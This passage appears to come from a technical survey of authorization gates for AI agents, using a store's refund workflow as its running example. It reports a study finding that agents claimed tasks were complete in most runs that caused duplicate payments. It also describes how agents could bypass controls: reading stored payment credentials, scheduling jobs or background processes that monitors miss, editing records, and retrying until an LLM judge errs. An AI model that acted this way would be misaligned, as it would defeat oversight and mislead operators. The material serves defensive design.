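| Nonce | A value accepted only once | A second use of the same decision |
| Principal | The support agent, acting for this customer | Another agent using the decision |
| State snapshot | `order/5b21` at version 17 | The $50 refund |
| Policy version | Version 42 of the refund rules | A limit that the finance team has just lowered |

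Santos-Grueiro's manifest also identifies the version of the software that will carry out the action and includes digests of the evidence behind each approval. If anything in the manifest changes after the checks, its digest changes and the authorization no longer matches it.

Each authorization can be used only once. In one atomic operation, a ledger marks it as used and returns a *lease*, which is permission to execute only this manifest. If two copies of the final step present the same authorization, only one gets a lease. The lease should be short, perhaps five seconds for a refund, so that a program that freezes and resumes an hour later no longer has permission to pay. Expiry isn't complete protection, because the program could freeze just after checking the clock and still pay when it resumes.

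If the ledger and the orders are in different systems, an order can change after the ledger has issued the lease. The shop can avoid this by keeping both in one database:

```
final_step(manifest, action):
    in one transaction:
        require digest(action) == manifest.action_digest
        require the manifest has not expired
        require the current policy version == manifest.policy_version
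        require the current order version == manifest.order_version
        require spend(manifest.authorization)   # fails if already spent
        reserve the amount and raise the order version
    # if any line fails, cancel the transaction and reject
    outcome = pay(action, key = manifest.idempotency_key)
    record(outcome)                             # paid, refused or unknown
```

The agent must not be able to edit the ledger. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keep approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent can't modify, and record how many times the system has executed each approval. They also keep this store separate because when an operator returns an agent to an earlier point after a mistake, the later part of its session history disappears. If that history were the only record that the agent had used an approval, the approval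 would look unused again.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) freezes each call before checking it. It stores every argument either by value or as a reference to a numbered version of a file or record, and refuses the call if a resource allows neither. Software that rewrites an authorized call can change its effects, so the strict version of the system checks the final call again. The experiments used a looser version that can send a repaired call without this second check, so the low attack rates reported don't show how well the strict rule works or how many legitimate tasks it would block.

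### What Context-to-Execution Integrity achieved

Santos-Grueiro tested his system on 400 tasks in which agents changed code repositories. For these tasks, the authorization covers the exact change to the repository, including the starting version, so the same patch can't run against a different version of the code. The results were:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| The system could not parse the model's output | 73 |
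| Parsed, but the change received no authorization | 61 |
| Authorized and executed, but the task failed | 35 |
| Total | 400 |

He observed no unauthorized execution. With zero cases in 400, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, even if the tasks were independent and typical of real use. The result is also largely due to the design, since a program that compares digests correctly will reject every mismatch. The test does show that the parts worked together over several hundred tasks with real models, but with a major drawback, since a third of the tasks ended without any execution.

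Other tests show more clearly what each part contributes. In one adversarial test, models could choose between an authorized action and one shaped by an attacker's text. They chose the attacker's version in 196 of 300 cases, so the gate had many such actions to stop. The full system rejected all 20 scripted attacks in another test, while a version that checked permissions for each field but had no ledger rejected 10. In ten tests of the ledger itself, the software tried to use authorizations 29 times. The ledger rejected 19 attempts and recognized two as retries, and no action ran twice.

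The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The computer that runs the gate and the tools behind it must be trustworthy. The policy must classify every field correctly, and the programs that decide which effects are acceptable must catch the bad ones. The record of what influenced the action must be complete. Every route to the side effect must pass through the gate. Santos-Grueiro makes no general claim that an outside service acts exactly once, because the ledger controls only how often the gate sends the request.

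### Crashes during the final step

The final step can crash at any line. Suppose it has no special help from the payment service:

| Moment of the crash | The shop's records | Has the customer received $120? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction commits | Authorization unspent, nothing pending | No |
| After the commit, before the payment | Authorization spent, $120 pending | No |
| After the payment, before recording it | Authorization spent, $120 pending | Yes |

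The first crash is harmless because the database discards the unfinished transaction, and the agent's program can send the request again with a new nonce. The other two crashes leave identical records, but the customer has the money in only one case. When the final step restarts, it can follow one of two simple rules.

It can refuse to send the payment again, which gives *at-most-once* execution. The customer never gets the $120 twice, but after the second crash she gets nothing. Or it can keep sending the payment until it receives a confirmation, which gives *at-least-once* execution. She always gets her money, but after the third crash she gets it twice. Changing the order of the steps doesn't help, because if the final step paid before marking the authorization as spent, a crash between the two would leave an unspent authorization for a refund the customer had already received.

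An idempotency key at the payment service resolves the conflict, because the final step can safely resend the payment request under the same key after a restart. The final step sends the request at least once and the service acts on it at most once, so the customer gets $120 exactly once. The final step must save the key before it pays, as the transaction above does. A key held only in memory would be lost in a crash, and the service would treat a request with a new key as a new refund.

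The key also prevents a second refund if a program freezes after checking its lease. If a recovery program has already sent the refund, the frozen program's late request carries the same key, so it has no effect.

### Treating a timeout as unknown

If a check times out, the system rejects the action, because nothing has happened yet. But if the payment times out, the customer may already have the money, so the final step has to record the outcome as unknown and keep the $120 reserved. Releasing it would let another worker refund the same money.

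If requests may arrive late and the payment service doesn't support idempotency keys, a program can't reliably issue a refund exactly once by checking whether it exists and resending the request if it doesn't. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this. Suppose a refund request times out at noon, either because the network lost it or because it is waiting in a queue. Until the queue moves, every query shows no refund in both cases, so the program can't tell them apart. To be sure of finishing the job if the request was lost, it must resend at some point, say at 12:05, which means it will also resend if the request is still in the queue. If the original then goes through at 12:10, the customer receives two refunds.

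Suppose a program always finishes the job within a time *T* when its request is lost, and new entries take up to *λ* to appear in queries. The program will then cause a duplicate whenever the original request is delayed by more than *T* + *λ*. It can prevent this only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, in which case the program can wait that long, plus *λ*, before it queries the service.

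Li also measured how agents behave in this situation. He built a set of simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work, and made them fail in controlled ways across 25,930 runs. Six leading models of September 2026, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had instructions to perform every action exactly once. They caused duplicates in the following shares of runs:

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
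|---|---|
| The service acted, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned a server error | 8% |
| The request timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models handled the first fault well because they checked before trying again. In the third, they checked too early. The failure rate there ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7, so a better model helps but doesn't solve the problem. In the fourth, the agent saw no error, so it had no reason to check. In 90% of the cases where agents caused a duplicate, they reported that they had completed the task, so an agent's own report is a poor way to find double payments.

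When Li let every service accept idempotency keys, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate in a test with four models fell from 28% to 4%. The 28% depends on the faults he injected, so it is weak evidence of how often real services fail. The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In the 432 late-request cases where the agent resent the request with its original key, no duplicate occurred. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both produced duplicates. The final step should therefore set the key itself and replace any key the model supplies.

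*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. This avoids storing a key, but it can lead to duplicate or missed refunds. With hour-long blocks, a request sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 would have two keys, so the customer could be paid twice. If she were owed two separate $20 refunds within the same hour, they would share a key, and she would get only one. A key from the shop's record of the task has neither problem. The same paper describes checking before a retry, without keys, as leaving a small window of risk. Li's 56% shows that the window can be large when requests arrive late.

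Waiting works if the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, 99% of runs had exactly one effect when agents waited two minutes before checking, compared with 39% when agents were left to themselves. Li then chose delays at random between 40 seconds and two hours. Even when the wait was based on an assumed maximum delay of an hour, only 84% of runs had exactly one effect, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys that the software attached automatically, 94% succeeded and the average run took a minute and a half.

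For the refund, the final step can proceed like this after a timeout:

1. Record the outcome as unknown, and keep the $120 reserved.
2. Ask the payment service for the result under the idempotency key. If the service reports a payment or a final refusal, record it and stop.
3. If the service has no result, send the same manifest again with the same key. "Not found" may only mean "not yet", so the key must not change.
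4. If the service doesn't support keys, wait out its guaranteed maximum delay, ask again, and resend only if the refund is still missing. If it guarantees no maximum, leave the case to a person.

The retry doesn't need a new authorization, because it completes the action the original authorization covered. But if the customer has since opened a dispute, the final step should only check the result and not send the payment again.

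Many software libraries resend failed requests automatically, which can undermine this procedure. In Li's tests, adding such retries reduced the share of runs with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%. The shop should turn off automatic retries for payments or make sure each one carries the original key.

### Closing the other routes

All of this fails if the agent can pay the customer some other way. Suppose the support agent can run programs on a server where the payment service's password is stored in a settings file. It could read the password and send the $180 refund directly, without a manifest, a check or a ledger entry. It could do this without intending to evade the gate, since an agent that receives a rejection may look for another way to finish its task.

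The strongest protection is to give the payment credentials only to the final step. The agent may still be able to connect to the payment service, but the service will refuse its request. The credentials should also permit only what the final step needs, so that someone who steals them can't, for example, redirect the shop's income.

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how much of an agent's activity such controls actually see. They list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. A tool call to a remote server is one. Others include a program that the agent starts, a direct network connection, a job handed to a scheduler, and a background process that continues after the tool call has ended. They then worked out which routes a control can check from each of several positions:

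| Position of the control | Routes it always checks (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 |
| Gateway that also handles local tool servers | 3 |
| Permission system inside the agent's own software | 5 |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 |

Some further routes depend on how the operator sets up the system. Five routes, including the scheduler and the background process, bypass every control above the kernel. Adding a second gateway or permission system doesn't help, because these routes don't go through either one.

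To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 scripted actions under each arrangement and compared the controls' records with what a separate sensor detected in the kernel. One arrangement combined the agent software's permission system with Microsoft's gateway, and together they checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials, took effect unchecked in every run.

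A control in the kernel produced nearly the opposite result, checking seven of the eight direct actions and none of the seven tool calls, although a kernel control could in principle observe both. Together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but not equally well. A kernel control can detect that a program opened a file or a connection, but not that the connection carries a $180 refund.

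The runs show that a complete log of checked tool calls can coexist with many unchecked actions, which an operator who reads only that log would not notice. They don't show that controls miss half of what agents do in practice, because Toyoda and colleagues chose the 15 actions themselves. Those actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the figures for the rest come from analysis alone. "Checked" means only that a control examined the action, and a control with bad rules might still allow it.

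The shop can protect its refunds without inspecting all 15 routes, because none of them leads to a payment without the credentials. File changes are harder to confine, because an agent that works on a computer usually has permission to write files there without a separate password. For such agents, a sandbox has to block the direct routes, as it did in Commey's tests.

Even for refunds, the operator has to look for less obvious routes. A tool that issues gift cards also gives money away. An agent that can edit the order table could reset the refunded amount to zero, and the gate would then approve a second refund based on false records. Staff may also issue refunds on the payment service's own website. If the worker in the opening example refunded the $50 there, the order would stay at version 17 in the shop's database, and the final step would still pay the $120. The shop can require staff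 to use the same reservation system, or the final step can read the total from the payment service just before paying. The second method leaves a short gap between the read and the payment, unless the payment service can make the payment conditional on the total.

Santos-Grueiro pairs each type of side effect with attempts to bypass the gate, such as calling a service through a different program. The shop can run similar tests from inside the agent's environment by searching for credentials, calling the payment service directly, scheduling a job to call it later, and trying to write to the order table. Every attempt should fail. The shop should repeat the tests whenever it gives the agent a new tool, which may bring its own credentials.

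## The order of the checks and their combined effect

The refund gate runs the schema, freshness, policy and simulation checks in that order before the final step pays the refund. Parts of this order are necessary for safety, and the rest only affects how much time and computing power the gate uses.

### What the order has to respect

Parsing comes first because every other check needs its result. The policy check can't compare the amount with the remaining $140 until the parser has produced a single amount, and the freshness check can't verify the signature without the digest of the canonical form. The parser also handles requests from unknown senders, so it needs limits, or one enormous request could keep the gate from processing others. The software built by Yuan and colleagues reads nested arguments to a depth of 32 and stops after 10,000 pieces of text. If it stops early, it treats the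 call as suspicious.

The gate must authenticate the sender before it reads private records. Otherwise, a stranger could propose refunds on guessed order numbers and learn from the responses which orders exist. Identical error messages wouldn't fully hide this, because a request that reaches the policy check takes longer to fail. The schema check therefore has two parts. The gate can parse text from anyone, but it must authenticate the connection before it uses the order table to turn order 7731 into `order/5b21`.

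The system should write a log entry after the checks, just before the side effect. Commey's broker for coding agents logs each authorization before it acts and the outcome afterwards, and it doesn't act if it can't write the first entry. If the broker crashes between the two entries, the operator finds an authorization without an outcome and knows what to investigate. This works after a power failure only if the first entry has already reached the disk, and Commey left off the setting that ensures this in his speed tests.

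These constraints don't determine the order of the freshness, policy and simulation checks, so the shop can choose it by cost.

### The cheapest order

A gate that stops at the first rejection spends nothing on the remaining checks. Let *c* be the cost of a check and *p* the share of requests that pass it. The second check runs only on the requests that pass the first, and so on, so four checks have an average cost per request of

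*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*c*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*c*₄.

The formula comes from factory inspection. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, credits it to Price, who in 1959 was looking for the cheapest sequence of tests for manufactured items. Price calculated the cost of every possible order, of which there are 24 for four tests and more than 3.6 million for ten. In 1960 Mitten published a much quicker solution, which Grieshop quotes. It divides each test's cost by its probability of rejection, *c*/(1 − *p*), and runs the tests from the lowest ratio to the highest.

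The proof needs only two neighbouring checks. For each request that reaches them, running check 1 first is cheaper when

*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ < *c*₂ + *p*₂*c*₁,

which rearranges to

*c*₁/(1 − *p*₁) < *c*₂/(1 − *p*₂).

Swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't affect the other checks, because the same share of requests passes both in either order. If a neighbouring pair breaks the rule, swapping it reduces the total work, so the sequence that takes the least work contains no such pair.

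The rule applies only if no technical constraint fixes the order, as Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar note in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*. The tests must also be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

Suppose the refund gate has these costs and pass rates:

| Check | Time | Requests that pass | *c*/(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | 0.1 ms | 95% | 2 ms |
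| Freshness | 1 ms | 99% | 100 ms |
| Policy | 5 ms | 90% | 50 ms |
| Simulation | 400 ms | 97% | 13,333 ms |

The ratio is the average time a check spends for each request it rejects. In the order of the table, the average time per request is

0.1 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.99 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 400 ≈ 344.3 ms.

Mitten's rule places the policy check before the freshness check, but this order saves only about 0.05 ms. Running the simulation first would raise the average time to about 405.6 ms.

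The order of the checks doesn't change the time for good requests, which go through all four and take 406.1 ms. The 18% of requests that the gate rejects take 61 ms on average in the table's order, compared with 403 ms if the simulation comes first.

The shop should keep the freshness check before the policy check, even though the reverse order is slightly faster on an ordinary day. If an agent gets stuck resending a valid refund, the freshness check rejects each copy after a total of 1.1 ms. With the policy check first, rejecting each copy would take 6.1 ms. Checking freshness first becomes the faster order when that check rejects more than 2% of requests, because its ratio then falls below 50 ms.

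The assumption of independence is doubtful here, since the $180 refund fails both policy and simulation. If the policy check has already removed most of the refunds that the simulation would reject, the simulation rejects far fewer than 3% of the rest. The cost formula still works if the team measures each check's pass rate among the requests that reach it. But those rates change with the order, so the team can't rely on a single ratio per check. It has to compare whole sequences, as Price did, which is easy because there are at most 24.

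### Parallel checks and slow checks

If all four checks ran at once, a good request would take 400 ms instead of 406.1 ms, because the gate would wait only for the slowest check. But the gate would also simulate the 15% of requests that a faster check would have rejected first. At 10,000 actions a day, that is about 1,500 extra simulations to save about 6 ms on each good request.

Running checks in parallel is more useful when several of them are slow, since two 400 ms simulations then take 400 ms instead of 800. Fokou's system runs a pattern matcher and a trained classifier side by side, and either can block the action. Parsing and authentication still have to finish first. Parallel checks should read the same snapshot of the records. Otherwise, the policy check might read the order before another worker refunds $50, and the simulation might read it afterwards. If they can't share a snapshot,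 the gate has to record which state version each check read and reject the action unless all those versions match the current one.

A slow check also gives the records more time to change before the final step. For an order that changes about once an hour, 400 ms hardly matters, because the chance of a change is about 0.01%. It matters for records that many customers share. Suppose the rules depend on the stock count of a popular item, which changes every two seconds on average and at random. The chance of at least one change during a 400 ms check is

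1 − e^(−0.4/2) ≈ 18%.

The final step compares state versions, so it would safely reject these requests, but the gate would have to restart and might fail again. For a check that takes 2.1 seconds, the chance rises to about 65%.

If the slow check doesn't depend on the changing record, the gate can run the policy check twice, once before the slow check to filter out obvious rejections and again afterwards on current data. For instance, a language model that compares the proposal with the customer's message doesn't need the stock count. The second run adds 5 ms and reduces the chance of a change before the final step to about 0.25%. The second run doesn't help if the slow check is a simulation that uses the stock count. In that case, the final step needs a direct condition such as "at least one item left" instead of a comparison of versions.

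### When to use up the nonce

Recording a nonce is a write that prevents the request from being used again. Its position in the order of checks therefore affects both the average work per request and whether a request that fails a later check can be retried.

The refund gate's freshness check uses up the nonce before the policy and simulation checks run. If an agent's program sends 1,000 copies of a valid $20 refund, the gate rejects 999 of them in about 1.1 ms each, or roughly a second of processing in total. But if a later check rejects the request or times out, the nonce is already used, so the program has to sign a new request even if the only problem was that the simulation service was restarting.

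If the gate used up the nonce after all the other checks, a temporary failure in one of them would not waste the nonce. But every copy would go through the simulation before the gate detected it as a duplicate, so the same 1,000 copies would take almost seven minutes of computing time.

A compromise is to look up the nonce early and mark it as used atomically in the final step. Any copy that arrives after the first refund has finished then fails the lookup and skips the slow checks. Copies that arrive during the first request's 406 ms pass the lookup because the nonce is still unused, so they all go through the slow checks, although only one of them can issue the refund.

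In both the late design and the compromise, a rejected request stays valid until its timestamp expires. Suppose the gate rejects a $140 refund because the customer has an open dispute, and the dispute closes ten seconds later. Anyone with a copy of the request could then resend it and trigger the refund. If the agent had already offered the customer store credit instead, the shop would compensate her twice. When the gate uses up the nonce early, it rejects the resent copy even after the dispute closes.

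Three published systems put this step in different places:

| System | What it uses up | When | Effect of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commey | The nonce of a request | Before resolving names and applying rules | The agent must sign a new request |
| Lan and colleagues | The nonce of a payment mandate | After the signature, age and context checks | The mandate stays usable if one of these checks fails |
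| Santos-Grueiro | A permission to act once | Checked in the gate, used up just before execution | The permission stays unspent |

The differences make sense because some of the things these systems use up are harder to replace than others. A program can sign another request in milliseconds, but a payment mandate carries the authority of a user who may be away, so wasting one could stop the purchase until she returns. Lan and colleagues' verifier checks the context before recording the nonce, which also prevents sabotage. If it recorded the nonce first, an attacker with a copy of the mandate could make it unusable by presenting it to the wrong merchant. The design doesn't protect the mandate from failures after the last check, so the mandate is lost if the merchant's system then goes down.

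Commey's system uses both positions. Its broker records request nonces early, but marks a person's approval as used only after working out again which file or program the request refers to and confirming that the approval covers it. A mismatched request therefore doesn't use up the approval.

Commey's measurements also show how much recording nonces early delays requests. For a request that does nothing, authentication takes 3.59 ms, mostly because the broker waits for the nonce to reach the disk. Resolving the request and applying the rules takes 0.012 ms. Under Mitten's rule, the broker would clearly apply the rules before writing the nonce to disk. Instead, it waits for the write even when it then rejects the request. It also handles one request at a time, so an agent that keeps sending forbidden requests slows down all the others. Commey excludes such overloading from the attacks his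 design is meant to stop.

The shop can follow the same principle as Commey. The freshness check uses up the agent's nonce immediately, since replacing it takes almost no effort. The final step uses up the gate's authorization, which took four checks and possibly a person's time to produce.

### What "read-only" can mean

Developers often require checks to be read-only, but the checks still need to write some records. The freshness check stores nonces, the gate logs its verdicts, and a rate limit needs a counter. A check can count as read-only if it has no side effects, meaning that it makes no change outside the gate that others can observe or that is hard to undo. This definition allows nonces, logs and counters inside the gate, but not a simulation that emails the customer.

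Counters need some care because they can change later verdicts. Fokou's system sends doubtful actions to a language model, with a default limit of 100 such calls a day. Someone who submits 100 doubtful actions can use up the limit even if none is approved. In the shop, a rejected refund mustn't count toward the $200 that the agent may refund automatically on an order, or a few mistaken proposals would block a legitimate refund.

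A check can also leak information. Suppose a prompt injection leads an agent to propose opening a web address that contains a customer's card details. If a check fetches the page to find out whether it is safe, the attacker's server receives the card details even if the gate then rejects the action. Comparing the address with a list of approved sites avoids this. Using a language model run by an outside company as a check raises a similar problem, because the company receives the contents of every action the model judges, including rejected ones. The shop has to decide which data such checks may send outside its systems before it can call the checks read-only.

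### How misses combine

Suppose each of four checks misses 10% of bad actions. If the misses are independent, a bad action gets past all four with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. This is the usual argument for adding layers, but it fails if the checks share a blind spot. If 5% of bad actions are invisible to all four, the total can't fall below 5%, which is 500 times the independent estimate. A fifth check with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

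Checks that read the same data are likely to share blind spots. If someone has entered an order's price as $420 instead of $240, the policy and simulation checks will both pass a $180 refund as within the limit. A $140 refund to a customer who falsely claims that her parcel never arrived can pass all four checks, because nothing in the request or the shop's records is wrong in form, age or amount.

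Fokou describes a blind spot of this kind in his own system. An agent can write a harmful program to a file and then run it, and the system checks the run command but doesn't analyse what the program does. He argues that layers of different types are unlikely to fail together, because text that deceives a language model probably won't also get past a pattern matcher. That is plausible for attacks that depend on wording, but not for attacks that can only be detected from information that none of the layers receives.

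Checks can also do better than the independent estimate if they cover different faults. In the payment simulation by Lan and colleagues, the nonce check stopped repeated mandates but missed redirected ones, and the context check did the reverse. If half of all attacks were repeats and half were redirections, each check alone would miss 50%. The independent estimate for the pair would be 25%, but together they would miss none. Santos-Grueiro's full system stopped 20 scripted attacks, and no partial version stopped them all. One that tracked where each argument came from rejected 12, and one with the single-use ledger but no check on individual fields rejected 8.

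The average miss rate per check is therefore a poor predictor of how many faults get past the whole gate. The schema check misses nearly every wrong amount, but this does no harm if the policy check catches them. For each kind of fault, the shop should identify which check would catch it and whether a second check, using different data, would too.

Repeated attempts work against the gate. A fixed rule gives the same verdict each time if the data hasn't changed, but a language model may not. If a model misses a bad action 10% of the time at random, an agent with five attempts gets it through with probability

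1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The gate should therefore keep the first rejection and apply it to identical proposals until the relevant records change.

### How false rejections combine

False rejections add up because one mistaken check is enough to stop a good action. If four independent checks each wrongly reject 1% of good actions, the gate rejects

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

The total would be 1% if the checks always made the same mistakes, and 4% if their mistakes never overlapped. These errors are in addition to the rejections that outages cause.

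Suppose the shop's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are bad, and every check looks for the same fault with the error rates above:

| Number of checks | Bad actions let through, independent misses | Bad actions let through, 5% invisible to all | Good actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.3 | 197 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 294 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 390 |

If the checks miss bad actions independently, the fourth check stops one additional bad action about every 11 days and rejects 96 additional good ones every day. It is then worth having only if a bad action does roughly 1,000 times as much harm as a false rejection. If the checks have the shared blind spot, the fourth stops an additional bad action only about every two and a half months. Money for a fourth similar check would probably be better spent on a new source of data.

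The shop could reduce false rejections by letting an action through when three of the four checks allow it, but this makes sense only if the checks all test for the same thing. With the same independent error rates, only 0.06% of good actions would be rejected, and 0.37% of bad ones would get through. However, a refund on a disputed order could be well formed, new and harmless in simulation, so it would go through even if the policy check rejected it.

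### Measured results from two systems

Fokou measured a complete system with several layers, as did Yuan and colleagues. Fokou's PARALLAX starts with fixed rules. If these don't settle the matter, the action goes to a pattern matcher and a trained classifier, then to a separate language model, and finally to a person. By default, the classifier skips seven types of action, such as writing files and sending email, because it raises too many false alarms on them, and the language model judges them instead. In the maximum-security setting, the classifier examines all types. *AEGIS*, by Yuan and colleagues, extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies policy rules.

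| | Fokou, default | Fokou, maximum security | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 280 of 280 (100%) | 48 of 48 (100%) |
| Legitimate actions rejected | 0 of 50 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 500 (1.2%) |

In both cases, the people who built the system also assembled the tests. Fokou's first runs exposed gaps, such as missing rules for files that hold passwords. He closed them, added 17 attack patterns and reported the results of the improved version, so the score reflects how well the rules fit attacks he already knew. The attacks may also have been easy to recognize, since all three language models he used as the agent refused to propose the harmful actions even without PARALLAX.

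The test of *AEGIS* has a similar limit, since most of the attack categories in the test match the categories of *AEGIS*'s patterns. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that fits no pattern could get through. The $180 refund contains no suspicious text, so only a policy rule written for refunds would stop it.

The samples are also small. Even if the tests were typical of real use, finding no false rejections in 50 actions and no misses in 48 attacks would be compatible with true rates of about 6%.

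The step from 98.9% to 100% in Fokou's results may be partly luck. One of the three attacks that got through by default was a command that lists a program's settings, which can include passwords, and the language model rated it harmless. According to the paper, shell commands take the same path under the default and stricter settings, so if this one went through the ordinary shell tool, the stricter setting can't explain why the system blocked it. The model probably gave a different answer in that run. The paper attributes four of the 18 false rejections to the same variation in the language model's verdicts between runs. The classifier caused the other 14, so the stricter setting itself accounts for a false rejection rate of about 28%.

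Adjusting a threshold can't fix those 14 errors, because the classifier made each one with full confidence. It was trained on text with and without prompt injections but tested on actions such as saving a file. Adding this layer to all action types blocked at most three more attacks and 14 more legitimate actions.

Fokou also reports which layer stopped each of the 280 attacks:

| Layer | Attacks stopped | Median time |
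|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 43 | Under 1 ms |
| Pattern matcher and classifier | 163 | 1.9 s |
| Language model | 73 | 2.1 s |
| Person | 1 | Not reported |

These counts don't measure how well each layer works by itself, because an attack that one layer stops never reaches the next. To find out whether the layers miss the same attacks, a team has to run every layer on every test action and compare the results.

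The counts cast doubt on the claim that the system remains safe when the language model's daily limit runs out. The language model and the human reviewer stopped 74 of the attacks, more than a quarter. The earlier layers might have caught some of these, but the claim holds for the rest only if the system rejects actions it can no longer send to the model.

PARALLAX also differs from the refund gate in that its fixed rules can allow an action outright, such as reading a file in the agent's own workspace. Fokou expects most legitimate actions to finish this way in under a millisecond. If 80% did and the rest took 2 seconds, the average would be 0.4 seconds. But the layers' miss rates don't multiply for these actions, because a mistake in the first rule is enough to let a bad action through. The shortcut is reasonable for reading harmless files, but for a refund it would skip the remaining checks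 to save less than half a second.

*AEGIS* is much faster, with a median delay of about 8 ms across 1,000 calls on a local computer, because it uses only patterns and rules. Most of the 1.9 seconds in PARALLAX comes from how the program loads its classifier, and Fokou expects a different design to reduce it to less than 50 ms.

All six actions that *AEGIS* wrongly rejected were database queries with conditions joined by OR, which also appear in a common type of attack. A fixed pattern rejects the same query every time, so retrying wouldn't help, and an agent that regularly writes such queries would have far more than 1.2% of its actions rejected. Yuan and colleagues suggest making an exception for the affected tools. That would let the legitimate queries through, but another check would then have to stop real attacks of this type made through those tools.

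## What happens to rejected and held actions

After the gate rejects the $180 refund, the shop may still owe the customer money, and the agent still has a task to finish. The reply from the gate affects whether the agent corrects the amount, repeats it or looks for another way to pay. A useful rejection might look like this:

```
verdict:   reject
kind:      correctable
code:      REFUND_EXCEEDS_BALANCE
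facts:     price 240.00, refunded 100.00, requested 180.00
source:    take the amount from the returned items on this order
attempts:  2 left
```

The agent looks up the returned items, finds that they cost $120 and proposes that amount. The `source` line follows *Environment Steering* (2026), in which a rejection contains the failed constraint, policy-specific advice, and the database tables from which the agent should derive its arguments. Without that line, an agent might propose $140 because it is the largest amount that passes.

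A rejection's code should stay the same even if someone rewords its message. Taneja and Weber's gate returned only a sentence, and their scripts had to extract the type of action from it, so rewording a refusal could have made the scripts silently miscategorize actions.

### How much a reason helps

In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents based on five models received either a bare denial or one with an explanation. Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, mainly because agents repeated themselves less. Agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions with explanations and 5.5% without them. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

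*MetaPermit* (2026) reports a similar test on 70 cases in which an attacker tried to misdirect one model. The agent completed the user's task in 60.0% of cases when it received a full explanation of the denial, 52.9% when it received a generic "Tool call denied" and 50.0% when it received no message. The difference between full and generic messages is five tasks, which is weak evidence by itself, but it is in the same direction as the earlier result.

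Some models fail to correct a rejected call even when the error message is precise. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), the refusals named the missing fields, yet one model sent the same faulty call four times and another tried four more wrong forms. This may be because the failed call stays in the conversation and the model copies it. If so, deleting the call and keeping only the reason for the rejection may help more than improving the message's wording.

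### Which actions the agent may retry

| Kind | Example | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable rejection | $180 when only $140 remains | The agent proposes a different action, a few times at most |
| Final rejection | A refund to someone who didn't place the order | The agent explains the refusal or passes the case to staff |
| Temporary fault | The refund records are offline | The agent's program resends the same action later, with a new nonce |
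| Hold | A $300 refund, above the automatic limit | The gate waits for a person |

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses separate messages for correctable and final refusals. The first is a request that the model consider a different tool, and the second is an instruction to call no tools and explain the refusal in plain text. A model can fail to follow that instruction, so the gate should also block further refund proposals in the same task.

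The agent's program should handle temporary faults without involving the model. The model has nothing to correct, and if it reads "records unavailable", it may change the amount or try another tool. *Soteria* (2026) instead returns both policy rejections and runtime errors, such as network timeouts, to the model for another try. Retrying is safe if a check timed out, but a payment that timed out may have gone through, so its retry needs the original idempotency key.

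Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that the label on an extra key can affect whether a model reuses the correct one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when a message called the extra key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly, but Luna's errors are another reason for the final step to set the key itself.

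A retry can also need new consent. In an airline case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool failed on a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking her. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up her confirmation, and the agent transferred her to a person. If the first attempt definitely had no effect, a gate could let the confirmation cover a retry with the same digest. Any other booking would need a new confirmation.

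### Limits on retries

In one task of the airline experiment, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept proposing actions that the policy checks rejected and never found a permitted plan. It failed all five attempts. The checks prevented the forbidden changes, but a real customer would have waited while the agent used up model calls.

A simple calculation shows why the limit can be low. Suppose the agent can solve half of the tasks that begin with a rejection, succeeding on each retry with probability 0.5, and can never solve the other half. After *k* failed retries, the chance that the task is solvable is

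0.5^*k* / (0.5^*k* + 1).

The first retry succeeds 25% of the time. After three failures, the chance that the task is solvable has fallen to 11%, so a fourth retry would succeed less than 6% of the time. Three retries complete seven out of eight solvable tasks. The figures depend on the assumptions, but each failure is evidence that the agent is stuck.

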